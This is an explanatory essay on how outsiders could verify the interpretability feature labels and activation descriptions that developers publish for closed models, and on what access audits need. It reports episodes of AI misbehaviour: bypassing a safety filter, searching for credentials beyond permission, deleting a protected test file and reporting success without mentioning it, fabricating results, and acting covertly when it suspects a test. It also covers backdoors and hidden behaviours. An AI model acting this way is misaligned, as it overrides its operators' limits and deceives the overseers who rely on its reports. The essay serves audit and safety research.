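# How outsiders could check the feature labels that AI developers publish for proprietary models

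## What a feature label claims and what is needed to check it

A large language model is a program that reads and writes text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that its developer sets by training it on examples. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google let customers use their strongest models but don't release the weights, so most people see only the models' inputs and outputs. The developers' researchers can also see the numbers that a model computes in between. They use tools to sort those numbers into "features", each of which they take to represent one concept, and they give each feature a short description, called a label.

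Developers now offer such labels as evidence about safety, as Anthropic did with a "guilt and shame" feature in the system card (the public report on a model's abilities and risks) for its Claude Mythos Preview. These documents usually give outsiders the label and a few chosen examples. Checking whether the label is right takes data that the developer holds.

### From activations to features

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called its internal activations. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a direction in that space is a particular mixture of the numbers.

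Single numbers in the list rarely have a clear meaning, because the same number may be high in unrelated contexts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, starts from the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions rather than single numbers, and that a model fits in more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. The study looks for these directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a very large set.

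Write x for the activation at one token. The SAE computes two things:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The matrix W_enc has one row per feature. ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so f lists how strongly each feature fires, and most of its entries are zero. The matrix W_dec has one column per feature, which is the feature's direction. The result x̂ approximates x. Training adjusts the two matrices and the two offsets, b_enc and b_dec, whose learned values are the dictionary weights, to reduce both the squared distance between x and x̂ and a penalty on the total amount of firing.

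As a toy example, suppose an activation has only two numbers, x = (2.0, 0.3), and the dictionary has three features, labelled "bridges", "cooking" and "French". Let the encoder rows be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), with an offset of −0.5 for each. The encoder computes 1.5, −0.2 and −2.8, and ReLU turns these into f = (1.5, 0, 0), so only "bridges" fires. If its direction is (1, 0) and b_dec is (0.4, 0.1), then x̂ = 1.5 × (1, 0) + (0.4, 0.1) = (1.9, 0.1). The rebuilt activation differs from the real one by (0.1, 0.2), which no feature accounts for. The label "bridges" plays no part in the calculation and is added afterwards by a person or a model.

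Real dictionaries are much larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on each token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% that no feature captured. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. The remaining 12 million or so are too many to read through by hand.

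### How a feature gets its label

So language models write the labels. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline built for openly available models. The pipeline runs the model over 10 million tokens of text and records where each feature fires. For each feature, it takes 40 snippets of 32 tokens, marks the tokens where the feature fired, and asks a second language model what the snippets have in common. The second model labelled one feature, which fired on phrases like "circle back" and "forced to retreat", as words for directional movement or change, often a return or reversal.

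At this point the label is a guess, so the next step is to score it. A model is given the label but not the activations, and predicts which new texts the feature fires on. Paulo and colleagues call this "detection" when the model judges whole passages, and "fuzzing" when it judges whether the words marked in a passage are the ones the feature fires on. In simulation, an older method, the model predicts how strongly the feature fires at every token, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the actual activations. Scoring can cost more than labelling. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), which used 50 firing and 50 non-firing texts per feature for each score, labelling 540 features cost about $5 and scoring the labels cost about $45.

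The quality of a label depends heavily on which snippets the labelling model is given. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the snippets where a feature fires most strongly often produces a specific label that describes those snippets well but misses the rest of what the feature does. Using snippets from across the range of strengths can produce a label too vague to be useful.

Researchers can also start from a concept and search the dictionary for features that go with it, which is quick but finds only what they thought to look for. Another method produces labels without examples. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to label a feature from its direction alone. Agreement with existing example-based labels ranged from about 4% to about 80%, depending on the model, the layer and the test set. The existing labels may also be wrong, so even high agreement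 doesn't show that the new labels are correct.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies and ranks the kinds of support a feature label can have. A label that rests only on selected activating examples is weakly supported. It has stronger support if it predicts when the feature fires on unseen text, including text where the feature should not fire. The strongest support comes from near misses and counterexamples, and from showing that the label separates the feature from similar ones. For closed models, outsiders usually get only the weakest kind of support.

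### Four claims in one label

A developer who labels a feature "guilt" and uses it to explain something a model did is making four claims. The first is that when the feature fires, guilt is present in the text (precision). The second is that when guilt is present, the feature fires (recall). The third is that strengthening or suppressing the feature changes the model's behaviour to match (causal role). The fourth is that the evidence came from a particular model, dictionary and body of text, and was chosen in a particular way (provenance).

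*FADE* (2025), a framework for grading labels automatically, assesses many of the same things. Its purity and responsiveness scores are close to precision and recall, its faithfulness score concerns causal role, and its clarity score measures whether someone could use the label to write text that activates the feature. It has no score for provenance, which outsiders reading about a closed model can't take for granted the way researchers running an open model can.

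Precision is the share of a unit's firings that fit the label, and recall is the share of the cases covered by the label that make the unit fire. A label can score well on one and badly on the other. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a unit that is shown pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and responds only to the dogs and the cat. The label "animal" fits every firing, so its precision is perfect, but its recall is only half because the unit responds to three of the six animals. If the label is "dog" instead, recall is perfect and precision falls to two thirds, because one of the three firings is for the cat. (Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two terms because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit.) They also tested 18 scores, taken from current use or textbooks, by deliberately corrupting correct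 labels, either deleting half of the cases a label covered or adding as many wrong ones. Only five scores dropped reliably in both tests. The common practice of scoring on a mixture of the strongest firings and random text was among the failures, and it lets overly broad labels through. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives a similar warning about broad labels and adds that the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

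To test precision, a checker needs a random sample of the feature's firings, including weak ones. Templeton and colleagues chose four features because their labels were straightforward, then had another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, grade roughly 1,000 firings of each from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). Strong firings scored very high and weak ones lower. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. A developer who showed only the top twenty firings would have hidden this decline.

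Measuring recall requires a different kind of data, because a list of a feature's firings omits the cases where it did not fire. The checker has to choose the text to test. Templeton and colleagues say they found recall hard to measure rigorously, and they offer only a basic check on encyclopaedia sentences in several languages. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) addressed part of the problem by having a model write new text similar to a feature's activating examples. Of 1,347 features with high label scores in one open dictionary, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts. Human judges could rarely tell the texts that failed to activate a feature from the original activating examples.

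One known cause of missed cases is that a specialised feature can take over from a general one, so that a "math" feature does not fire when an "algebra" feature does. This is a problem for safety evidence because if a guilt feature misses half the cases of guilt, its failure to fire during misconduct is only weak evidence that guilt was absent.

### Why examples cannot establish a causal role

Checking a claim about a feature's causal role requires steering, which means changing the feature while the model runs and observing the output. In the *FADE* procedure, as described in *Semantic Regexes* (2025), a judge model reads text generated with the feature amplified and text generated with it removed, and rates how well each matches the label.

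To suppress "bridges" in the toy dictionary above, the experimenter subtracts 1.5 × (1, 0) from x and gets (0.5, 0.3). Replacing x with the SAE's reconstruction, minus the feature, would instead give (0.4, 0.1). Any change in the model's output would then reflect both the removal of the feature and the SAE's reconstruction error. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the error term in place for this reason, and comparing the result with edits of the same size that should have no effect.

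In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) argue that one cannot, in general, infer a feature's effect on the output from when it fires. Ordinary text moves a model's activations only in certain directions. An edit can move them in other directions, and records of ordinary text don't show how the model responds there. Experiments on four pairs of open models and dictionaries support this. Where switching off a single feature had some effect, predictions from how its firing varied with the output got the direction of the effect right in 17–35% of cases. Predictions from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each activation, got it right in 91–97%. In one prompt about the language people speak in Turkey, removing the feature that a standard method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while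 removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

A successful steering test supports a claim about what the edit does, but it does not establish that the feature drove the model's behaviour on some earlier occasion. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a case in which an edit changed the answer through a route in the network that the model had not been using before the edit. Conversely, suppressing a feature that the model does use may change nothing, because a redundant route takes over. Claims about earlier behaviour therefore need further evidence, such as tests of the alternative routes.

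### Provenance and the problem of selection

Outsiders need a feature's serial number as well as its label, because different features often share a label. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two small open models and found only 235 different labels. About 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features, at 18 different sites in the two models. On average, knowing the label still leaves the equivalent of about seven equally likely features. The collection leans heavily towards grammar, which probably inflates the overlap. But the usual scores would miss the problem in any collection, because they measure only whether a label fits its own feature, not whether it fits similar features just as well.

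Dictionaries also differ between training runs, even when the training procedure is nominally the same. A useful record therefore lists the model version, the layer, the dictionary, the feature's number in that dictionary, the text that produced the examples, and the settings of any steering experiment. It must also include how the researchers chose the feature, which is the easiest detail to leave out.

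A 2,000-token transcript in which a model deletes a file against instructions and then removes the traces would contain close to 600,000 feature firings, at nearly 300 per token. If one in 10,000 happened to fit a given story about the model's motives, a researcher looking for that story would find about 60. The one-in-10,000 rate is invented, but the pool of firings really would be that large. A reader who sees only the chosen firing cannot tell whether it was the first one the researcher looked at or the best of hundreds of thousands.

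*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that appeared to predict social emotions. They had run many comparisons without correcting for the number. The paper describes an equivalent for language models, in which an uncorrected analysis of 300 film-review sentences and a network with random weights found internal patterns that correlated with whether the review was favourable. A standard statistical correction removes those false correlations. But the correction does not help when several incompatible explanations fit the same data equally well, and the chance of choosing a spurious one grows with the number of explanations considered. Other researchers have trained SAEs on networks with random weights and also found features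 that look interpretable.

Statistical methods can partly protect against chance matches if the checker knows how many features were considered. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, paired each candidate feature with a synthetic one that had the same pattern of correlations but no information of its own about the target, which was again whether a film review was favourable. How often the synthetic features outperform the originals shows how many matches to expect by chance. With the expected share of false discoveries held to 10%, 129 of 512 candidates passed. Enkhbayar reads the other three quarters as noise or spurious correlation, which goes too far, since a feature that fails to track sentiment may track something else. The result also comes from a single experiment on a very small model, with candidates selected beforehand for being highly active. Still,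 the method shows that a proper correction requires the full list of candidates, including those that failed.

A simpler safeguard is to choose features on one set of texts and evaluate them on another. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) does this and reports two problems with how features were selected. Ranking features by how often they fired favored those that were always on, so every "most interpretable" feature had "the" as its top token. The twelve features that at first ranked as most selective depended on tokens that appeared only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text, too few to experiment on. A reader shown only the selected features and their labels could not have spotted either problem.

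### Kinds of access

The tests a checker can run depend on the access the developer grants. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes five kinds. Black-box access lets the checker only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as some activations or output probabilities. White-box access gives the checker full access to weights, activations and gradients, and lets them modify the model. De facto white-box access lets the checker run any of the same analyses through an intermediary, without being able to copy the weights. Outside-the-box access provides information about how the developer built and tested the model, such as code, data and internal findings.

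Black-box access is not enough to check any of the four claims, because a model's output does not show which features fired. For precision, the developer can publish a sample of firings without giving anyone access to the model, although readers then have to trust that the sample is random. Recall could be checked through a narrow grey-box service that takes the checker's text and returns the activation of a single named feature. Casper and colleagues place interpretability research in general at the de facto white-box level or above. A free choice of steering experiments requires that level, though a developer could offer a few fixed ones through more limited access. Checking provenance requires outside-the-box access to the developer's records, because even all the weights of the model and the dictionary would not show how many features the developer looked at before choosing one to publish.

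## Labels used as safety evidence in the Claude Mythos Preview system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has 32 pages on the model's internals. Most readers lacked even black-box access to the model. Anthropic had decided against a general release, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access only to selected partners for defensive security work. The company judged the model the best-aligned it had trained, but it had also seen rare cases of reckless behaviour and cover-ups in earlier versions, and it used features to investigate what was happening inside the model in those cases.

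### How Anthropic found its examples

Anthropic trained its SAE on a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. It used a snapshot (a saved intermediate version) from post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how the model behaves. It listed concepts to watch for, including deception, distress, unsafe behaviour and "reward hacking" (getting a good score without doing the task as intended). Anthropic found the features that matched each concept using sets of contrasting texts built by an automated pipeline. Researchers then added features they had noticed while reading individual transcripts.

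At intervals during post-training, Anthropic sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation in each one. It flagged a transcript if that maximum fell in the 99th percentile of a reference set. A Claude model helped sort the flagged transcripts into groups. Anthropic discarded the groups in which a feature had fired for uninteresting reasons, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. People then reviewed the most worrying of the remaining groups.

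A flag of this kind means little by itself. If the training transcripts resemble the reference set, every feature will flag about 1% of them, even if none contain misbehavior. If 100 features fired independently, at least one would flag about 63% of such transcripts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The 100 is hypothetical, because Anthropic doesn't say how many features it watched, and real features overlap, which would lower the share. Anthropic sensibly used the flags to decide what to read. But it doesn't report how many transcripts it sampled, flagged or threw out, and the published episodes are a handful picked from many more.

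Anthropic adds that it never used feature activations directly as a training signal. This assurance matters because a model trained to keep a "deception" feature inactive might learn to deceive without activating it.

### The guilt label and the four claims

In the episode behind the guilt label, the model had to make a code change that involved deleting files. A bug in the training environment had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. While it was considering this plan, a feature that Anthropic labels "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired. The solution worked, but Anthropic was concerned about the effect of training on it. If the model represents ignoring an implied restriction as morally wrong, and training rewards it for ignoring the restriction anyway, it could in principle learn to ignore other instructions too.

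That is a lot to conclude from one feature. Alongside the transcript excerpt, the system card shows the texts on which the feature fires most strongly and its top "output effects", the tokens that it most directly makes more or less likely. This is enough to test only one of the label's four claims, precision, and only for the strongest firings. Readers can't tell from this whether the weaker firings have anything to do with guilt, and Templeton and colleagues found that labels fit weak firings less well.

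Anthropic also infers more from a label than the label describes. It had to discard cases in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about a concept, so the features on its watch list evidently fire in those cases too. A guilt feature's firing may show that guilt is somehow involved, but concluding that the model represents its own action as wrong requires a further inference.

In another episode, Anthropic did not infer from the active features that the model thought it was doing something wrong. A safety filter had stopped the model from putting a dangerous permission setting into a script, and the model planned a way around the filter. Features for policy violation, evasion and secrecy fired. However, output from a second tool, which describes activations in free text, indicated that the model regarded the plan as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the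 act of getting around a check. It reports no such second reading for the emptied files.

Recall is a bigger problem, because Anthropic reports no test of it for the guilt feature and another finding suggests that the dictionary has gaps. That finding comes from a transcript in which the model had instructions not to modify any test files, but deleted one that its own changes had broken and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The free-text tool picked up references to grading on about 10% of the tokens, but Anthropic found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader. It suspects that the dictionary was too small to have learned one.

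That explanation is plausible, but it weakens a conclusion that Anthropic draws elsewhere. In a different session, the model ran an overly broad search and found an answer it had been told not to look up. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the breach was an accident. It may well have been, but if the dictionary can lack a feature for being graded, it can also lack one for intending to look up a forbidden answer.

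Anthropic reports no experiment in which it strengthened or suppressed the guilt feature, so the feature could have made the model's behavior less likely, made it more likely or had no effect. The output effects don't show which, because researchers usually compute them by sending a feature's direction straight to the model's output stage, which in this case would skip the last third of the layers.

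The text gives only part of the provenance. It includes the approximate layer but omits the snapshot, the size of the dictionary, the feature's number in it, and who or what wrote the label. It also doesn't specify whether the guilt feature was on the original list or was added after a researcher noticed it in a transcript. If someone added it because it had fired somewhere interesting, the selection risk described earlier is much greater.

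### When strengthening a "risky" feature makes the model safer

For some other features, Anthropic did run steering experiments, and the results show how little a label reveals about what a feature does. In one session, the model lacked the credentials it needed to finish a task and searched for them in parts of the system that it had no permission to use. Researchers replayed the session while steering with a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code". Strengthening the feature sharply reduced the search for credentials, although the label might suggest it would increase risky behaviour. Often the model stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to go on. Suppressing the feature also reduced the search, but without the refusals. The model didn't consider looking for credentials and worked on the task by ordinary means.

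Anthropic reports, without showing data, that in some other settings a moderate push towards such a feature made the bad action more common, and refusals took over only at higher strengths. It attributes this to the features carrying both the idea of the forbidden action and a sense that the action is bad. On this account, a small push evokes the idea of the action, and a large one triggers a refusal. As support, Anthropic notes that the ten emotion directions most similar to "unsafe and risky code" all represent negative, agitated emotions, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". The similarity is slight, since the top three each have a cosine of 0.13 with the feature, an angle of about 83 degrees, though unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually even closer to 90.

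Whatever the mechanism, steering the feature in only one direction could mislead a researcher. One who only suppressed it would conclude that it promotes the search for credentials, while one who only strengthened it would conclude that it discourages the search. Someone monitoring the model who saw the feature activate could be seeing the start of either a violation or a refusal.

Anthropic computed a direction for each emotion by comparing the model's activations on stories about characters who feel it. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take destructive actions more often, while steering towards frustration or paranoia had the reverse effect. Anthropic found these results somewhat unexpected. If guilt works like the other negative emotions, the feature that fired over the emptied files may have made destructive actions less likely, and its firing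 would be mildly good news. Testing this would require steering that feature in that episode.

Even a good steering result may not hold for later versions of a model. Anthropic found that a feature's influence on behaviour often changed during post-training, which made it hard to attribute changes in behaviour to changes in how much a feature fired. Searching the training data for phrases and commands typical of the bad behaviour sometimes worked better. The white-box analyses used various early versions of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic warns that the behaviours may not fully represent those of the final model. Its experiments on destructive actions used a version that was more prone to them, and it has not seen the cover-ups in the final version. A reader who accepted every label would therefore still have to assume that the features had the same meanings and effects in the model that partners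 received.

### Descriptions without a dictionary

The free-text tool in the card, called an activation verbalizer, is a language model that takes in the activation at a single token and writes a short English description of it. Unlike an SAE, it isn't limited to the features in a dictionary and doesn't need a label for each one. Anthropic trained an earlier version of Mythos Preview to do this. Anthropic warns that verbalizers may confabulate, for instance by inventing details of the text the model was reading. But it regards repeated mentions of a concept, especially across several tokens, as solid evidence that the activations represent it.

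A month after the card, Anthropic's researchers published the training method. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, pair the verbalizer with a second model, the reconstructor, which reads the description and tries to rebuild the activation from it. Together the two make up a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Write h for the activation, z for the description and AR(z) for the reconstruction. Training reduces the average squared error:

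L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, where h̄ is the average activation:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

These formulas don't require the description to be true or even readable. The descriptions are readable because, before the main training, both halves learn from a Claude model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, and a penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to the style of those summaries.

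The method has produced hypotheses that held up. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages, and the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was really a speaker of that language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a cause and found faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. Readers can accept this explanation without trusting the NLA, because the faulty data is independent evidence for it.

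Individual statements are much less reliable. The descriptions often make false claims about the input text, and the rate of false claims stays roughly flat during training. Broad claims and claims that recur across tokens are more likely to be true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports that, for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. These rates cover only claims that a checker can compare with the text. There is no such rate for claims about what the model was thinking, which are the ones that matter as safety evidence.

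The same article reports an outside test of the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The experimenters trained one NLA in the normal way and another whose starting summaries they had asked Claude to make false. The normal NLA ended with an FVE of 0.70 and the false-start NLA with 0.68, although 99.3% of the latter's claims were implausible. Even in the normal NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main training. One likely reason for the similar scores is that reconstruction depends mostly on the part of a description about the final token, which Claude usually quoted correctly even when told to make things up. Training did remove text that didn't help reconstruction. When the experimenters ended every starting summary with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps.

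This was a small model trained on a fifth of the usual documents, and the Opus 4.6 NLA produces far more plausible claims. But the Opus 4.6 NLA also has a lower reconstruction score (an FVE of 0.61), so a better score doesn't mean more truthful descriptions.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give a reason to expect this. They divide a description into a part that identifies an activation and a part that explains what it does. Suppose an NLA writes that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it represents the model's decision to soften bad news. The listed words alone may be enough for the reconstructor to reconstruct the activation. If so, the score doesn't depend on whether the explanation is true. Replacing the explanation with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class,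 would change the score only as far as the new wording changed the reconstruction.

Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that Anthropic's researchers recommend treating NLA output as a source of hypotheses and checking it by other means. They object that these other means are missing where they are most needed, because nobody can independently confirm whether a production model believes it is being tested or whether it is hiding a goal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a partial answer. They changed conditions that should make a model more or less suspicious of being tested, for example by making the prompts more realistic, and the NLA's measure of suspicion changed as predicted. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state tracking how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way. This seems right, though each new test of this kind that the measure passes rules out some of the rival explanations.

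Under these proposals, a developer would test a sample of the explanatory statements by intervening on the model, print those statements separately from the identifying ones, and publish the error rate on checkable claims as a minimum estimate of the error rate on the rest. Auditors would accept an explanatory statement only after it had passed an intervention test. The guilt label would benefit from the same treatment. "Fires on text about guilt" identifies the feature and could be supported by a sample of activating text. "The model represents emptying the files as morally wrong" explains an action, so it needs a separate test.

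### Disclosure for other closed models

Developers have sometimes shown more of a closed model's features in research than Anthropic did in this card. In 2024 Anthropic put a browser of Claude 3 Sonnet features online. OpenAI's 2024 work on scaling sparse autoencoders included a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 and an online viewer, but OpenAI released dictionary weights only for an older, open model. Gemma Scope, Google's large public release of dictionaries, covers its open Gemma models, not its closed Gemini models. None of these releases let outsiders check a label that a developer was using to explain a closed model's misconduct.

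Anthropic's safety documents have moved towards free text. In early 2026, Anthropic used SAE features alongside a forerunner of the verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6. By September, the white-box section of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, relied on an NLA and contained no SAE labels. A Claude-based investigator read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged and looked for places where the NLA's descriptions differed from what the model had said or went beyond what its behaviour showed. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. All the activations came from an early snapshot of the model.

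Anthropic names ten patterns of behaviour found in this way and illustrates two. In one, the model told a user that one version of a game-playing program had won decisively in its "runs", although it had no means of running code. Readers can therefore tell that the result was fabricated, but the claim that the model knew it was fabricating rests on the NLA. Anthropic describes the pattern closest to the guilt label, "awareness of wrongdoing", in one sentence, without an example or a count of cases. For the emptied files, readers could at least see a transcript excerpt and the texts that most strongly activated the feature.

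Outsiders can study the method because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and a set of NLAs for open models. Releasing the NLAs for Claude would come close to publishing Claude's own weights because, unlike an SAE, an NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes.

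## The argument that querying a model is not enough for an audit

Most people who want outsiders to see inside closed models want to know whether a model is dangerous, rather than to check its feature labels. They argue that an auditor who can only send a model questions will miss too much. The best-known version of this argument is in the 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues that distinguished the five kinds of access. As far as the public knew at the time, outside auditors of the leading models had only black-box access, plus whatever the developers chose to include in documents such as model cards.

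### What an auditor can miss

The argument is that a model has far too many possible inputs to try them all, so an auditor has to guess which ones matter and may never find a failure that only a rare input sets off. Such inputs include jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and backdoor triggers (secret inputs that switch on a particular behaviour). Querying can therefore prove that a failure exists, but not that there are none.

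Queries also don't let an auditor study the parts of a system separately. In a commercial chatbot, one filter may screen the user's message before it reaches the model, and another may check the answer. A refusal looks the same from outside whichever part produced it, so the auditor may conclude that the model is cautious when a filter was responsible.

The results also depend on which questions the auditor asks. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning is biased. A developer who knows the questions in advance can train the model to answer them well without fixing the fault.

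Finally, Casper and colleagues argue that black-box explanations can mislead. Methods based on how outputs change with inputs often fail to identify the real cause of a decision, and a model's own explanation may not describe what happened inside it. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) have since measured the effect of false explanations in *Pando*. They trained 720 copies of a small open model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that used one to four of ten listed facts. Some copies also learned to state the real rule, some to state a false one, and the rest to give no explanation. A second AI saw ten decisions and had to predict the others. It was 81.8% accurate with truthful explanations and 73.1% accurate with false ones, which was no better than the 75.0% it achieved from the decisions alone.

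White-box access doesn't reduce the number of inputs, but it makes the search less blind. Gradients show which small changes to an input would push the model towards a bad answer. An auditor can also change the activations directly, to find out whether some internal state leads to trouble before knowing of any input that produces it. Casper and colleagues list the main techniques with the access that each one needs:

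| Least access needed | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Test sets; attacks written by hand; attacks developed on another model; searches for attacks that don't use gradients |
| Grey-box | Searches for attacks guided by output probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Attacks that use gradients; attacks on activations; mechanistic interpretability; fine-tuning (further training) |
| White-box | Copying the weights |
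| Outside-the-box | Reviews of methods, data and source code; tests designed to complement the developer's own |

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, includes work with features and needs at least de facto white-box access. Of the techniques in the table, only copying the weights requires full white-box access, so a developer could in principle allow all the others without handing over the model.

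### The sycophancy example

Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to show what interpretability could add. Suppose an auditor worries that a model gives different answers to conservatives and liberals. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect answers and look for a pattern. With access to the activations, the auditor could train a classifier (a program that sorts examples into groups) to detect whether the user had revealed conservative or liberal views. If this proved impossible, the model would have no information about the user's politics to pander to, which would be stronger evidence against sycophancy than any number of even-handed answers.

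The logic is sound, but auditors will rarely get that result. A capable model that has just read "as a conservative" will almost certainly represent that fact in its activations, because following the conversation requires it. The classifier will then succeed, but this won't show whether the model panders. Even if one classifier failed, a better one might succeed. To learn whether the model panders, the auditor would have to find out what causal role the information plays in the model.

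Queries can also detect sycophancy better than the example suggests, at least when the model is sycophantic. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. They then had an AI investigator look for the behaviours, one of which was deferring to users who are wrong. An investigator that could only chat with the model identified this behaviour in 17 of 64 runs. One that could also read the results of an automated tool's longer test conversations with the model identified it in 41. Neither looked at any activations. But these experiments tested only whether investigators could find sycophancy that exists, and Casper and colleagues are right that queries are much worse at showing that a model isn't sycophantic.

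### The case for black-box access as the minimum

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) ask what minimum access an auditor needs. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the design of the untrained model and the trained model itself. The same data, procedure or design can produce models that behave very differently, so an auditor can only tell how the system in use behaves from the trained model. They conclude that every auditor should have at least black-box access, the weakest form of access to the trained model.

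They also see practical advantages in querying. Queries reveal little about a developer's secrets, and they let the auditor try situations that haven't arisen yet. The same test works on systems with very different internals. They write that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". Deeper access brings the auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system, which could take away the developer's competitive advantage or help an attacker.

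This is less of a disagreement than it looks. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is sometimes insufficient, and they cite the earlier paper for the point that deeper access can tell people more about how to fix a fault. They differ mainly over the default. For them, each audit has to justify any access beyond queries, and they propose to settle the matter with a hypothesis test. Write f for the system, treated as a function from inputs to outputs, and let g(f) measure how far it exceeds some limit, so that it complies if g(f) is zero or less. The auditor then tests

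H₀: g(f) ≤ 0 against H₁: g(f) > 0

The null hypothesis, H₀, is presumed true until the evidence is strong enough to reject it. Presuming compliance puts the burden of proof on the auditor, so the developer has a reason to disclose as little as possible. Presuming non-compliance instead shifts the burden to the developer, who then gains by disclosing more. Once the parties have agreed on the presumption, a tolerable error rate and some assumptions about the data, they can use statistics to work out what evidence the audit needs.

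Whether a feature label passes a check can depend heavily on whether it is presumed true or false. Suppose a developer claims that at least 80% of a feature's firings fit its label, and a checker reads a random sample of 50. The parties accept at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the presumption. If they presume that the claim is true, the checker can reject it only if 16 or more of the firings don't fit. If they presume that it is false, the developer can establish it only if 5 or fewer don't fit. If 6 to 15 don't fit, or if the developer releases no firings at all, the claim stands under the first presumption and fails under the second. A developer that offers a label as safety evidence has made the claim and holds the data, so it should have to prove the claim.

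### Models that recognise tests

Cen and Alur contrasted AI systems with human hiring managers, who can make an audit useless by misreporting whom they would really hire. That contrast is weaker now, because some language models create much the same problem by behaving differently when they suspect a test.

*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy post from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, argues that auditors need more than queries mainly because models may behave differently when they suspect a test. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing passages in which the model speculated that it was being tested raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, adding such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An auditor who relied on the 13.2% figure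 would have underestimated the rate of covert actions by almost half.

That experiment is good evidence that black-box results can mislead, but it doesn't show that auditors need activations, because it required only the ability to edit the model's reasoning. The case for activations depends on a model suspecting that it is being tested without writing this down. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview, in which internal measurements and the activation verbalizer indicated unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. Apollo wants evaluators to have activations by default wherever they can reasonably suspect such unspoken awareness. It also wants outside evaluators to have the same kinds of access as a developer's own evaluators, including access to versions of the model in which the developer has suppressed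 the internal signs of test awareness.

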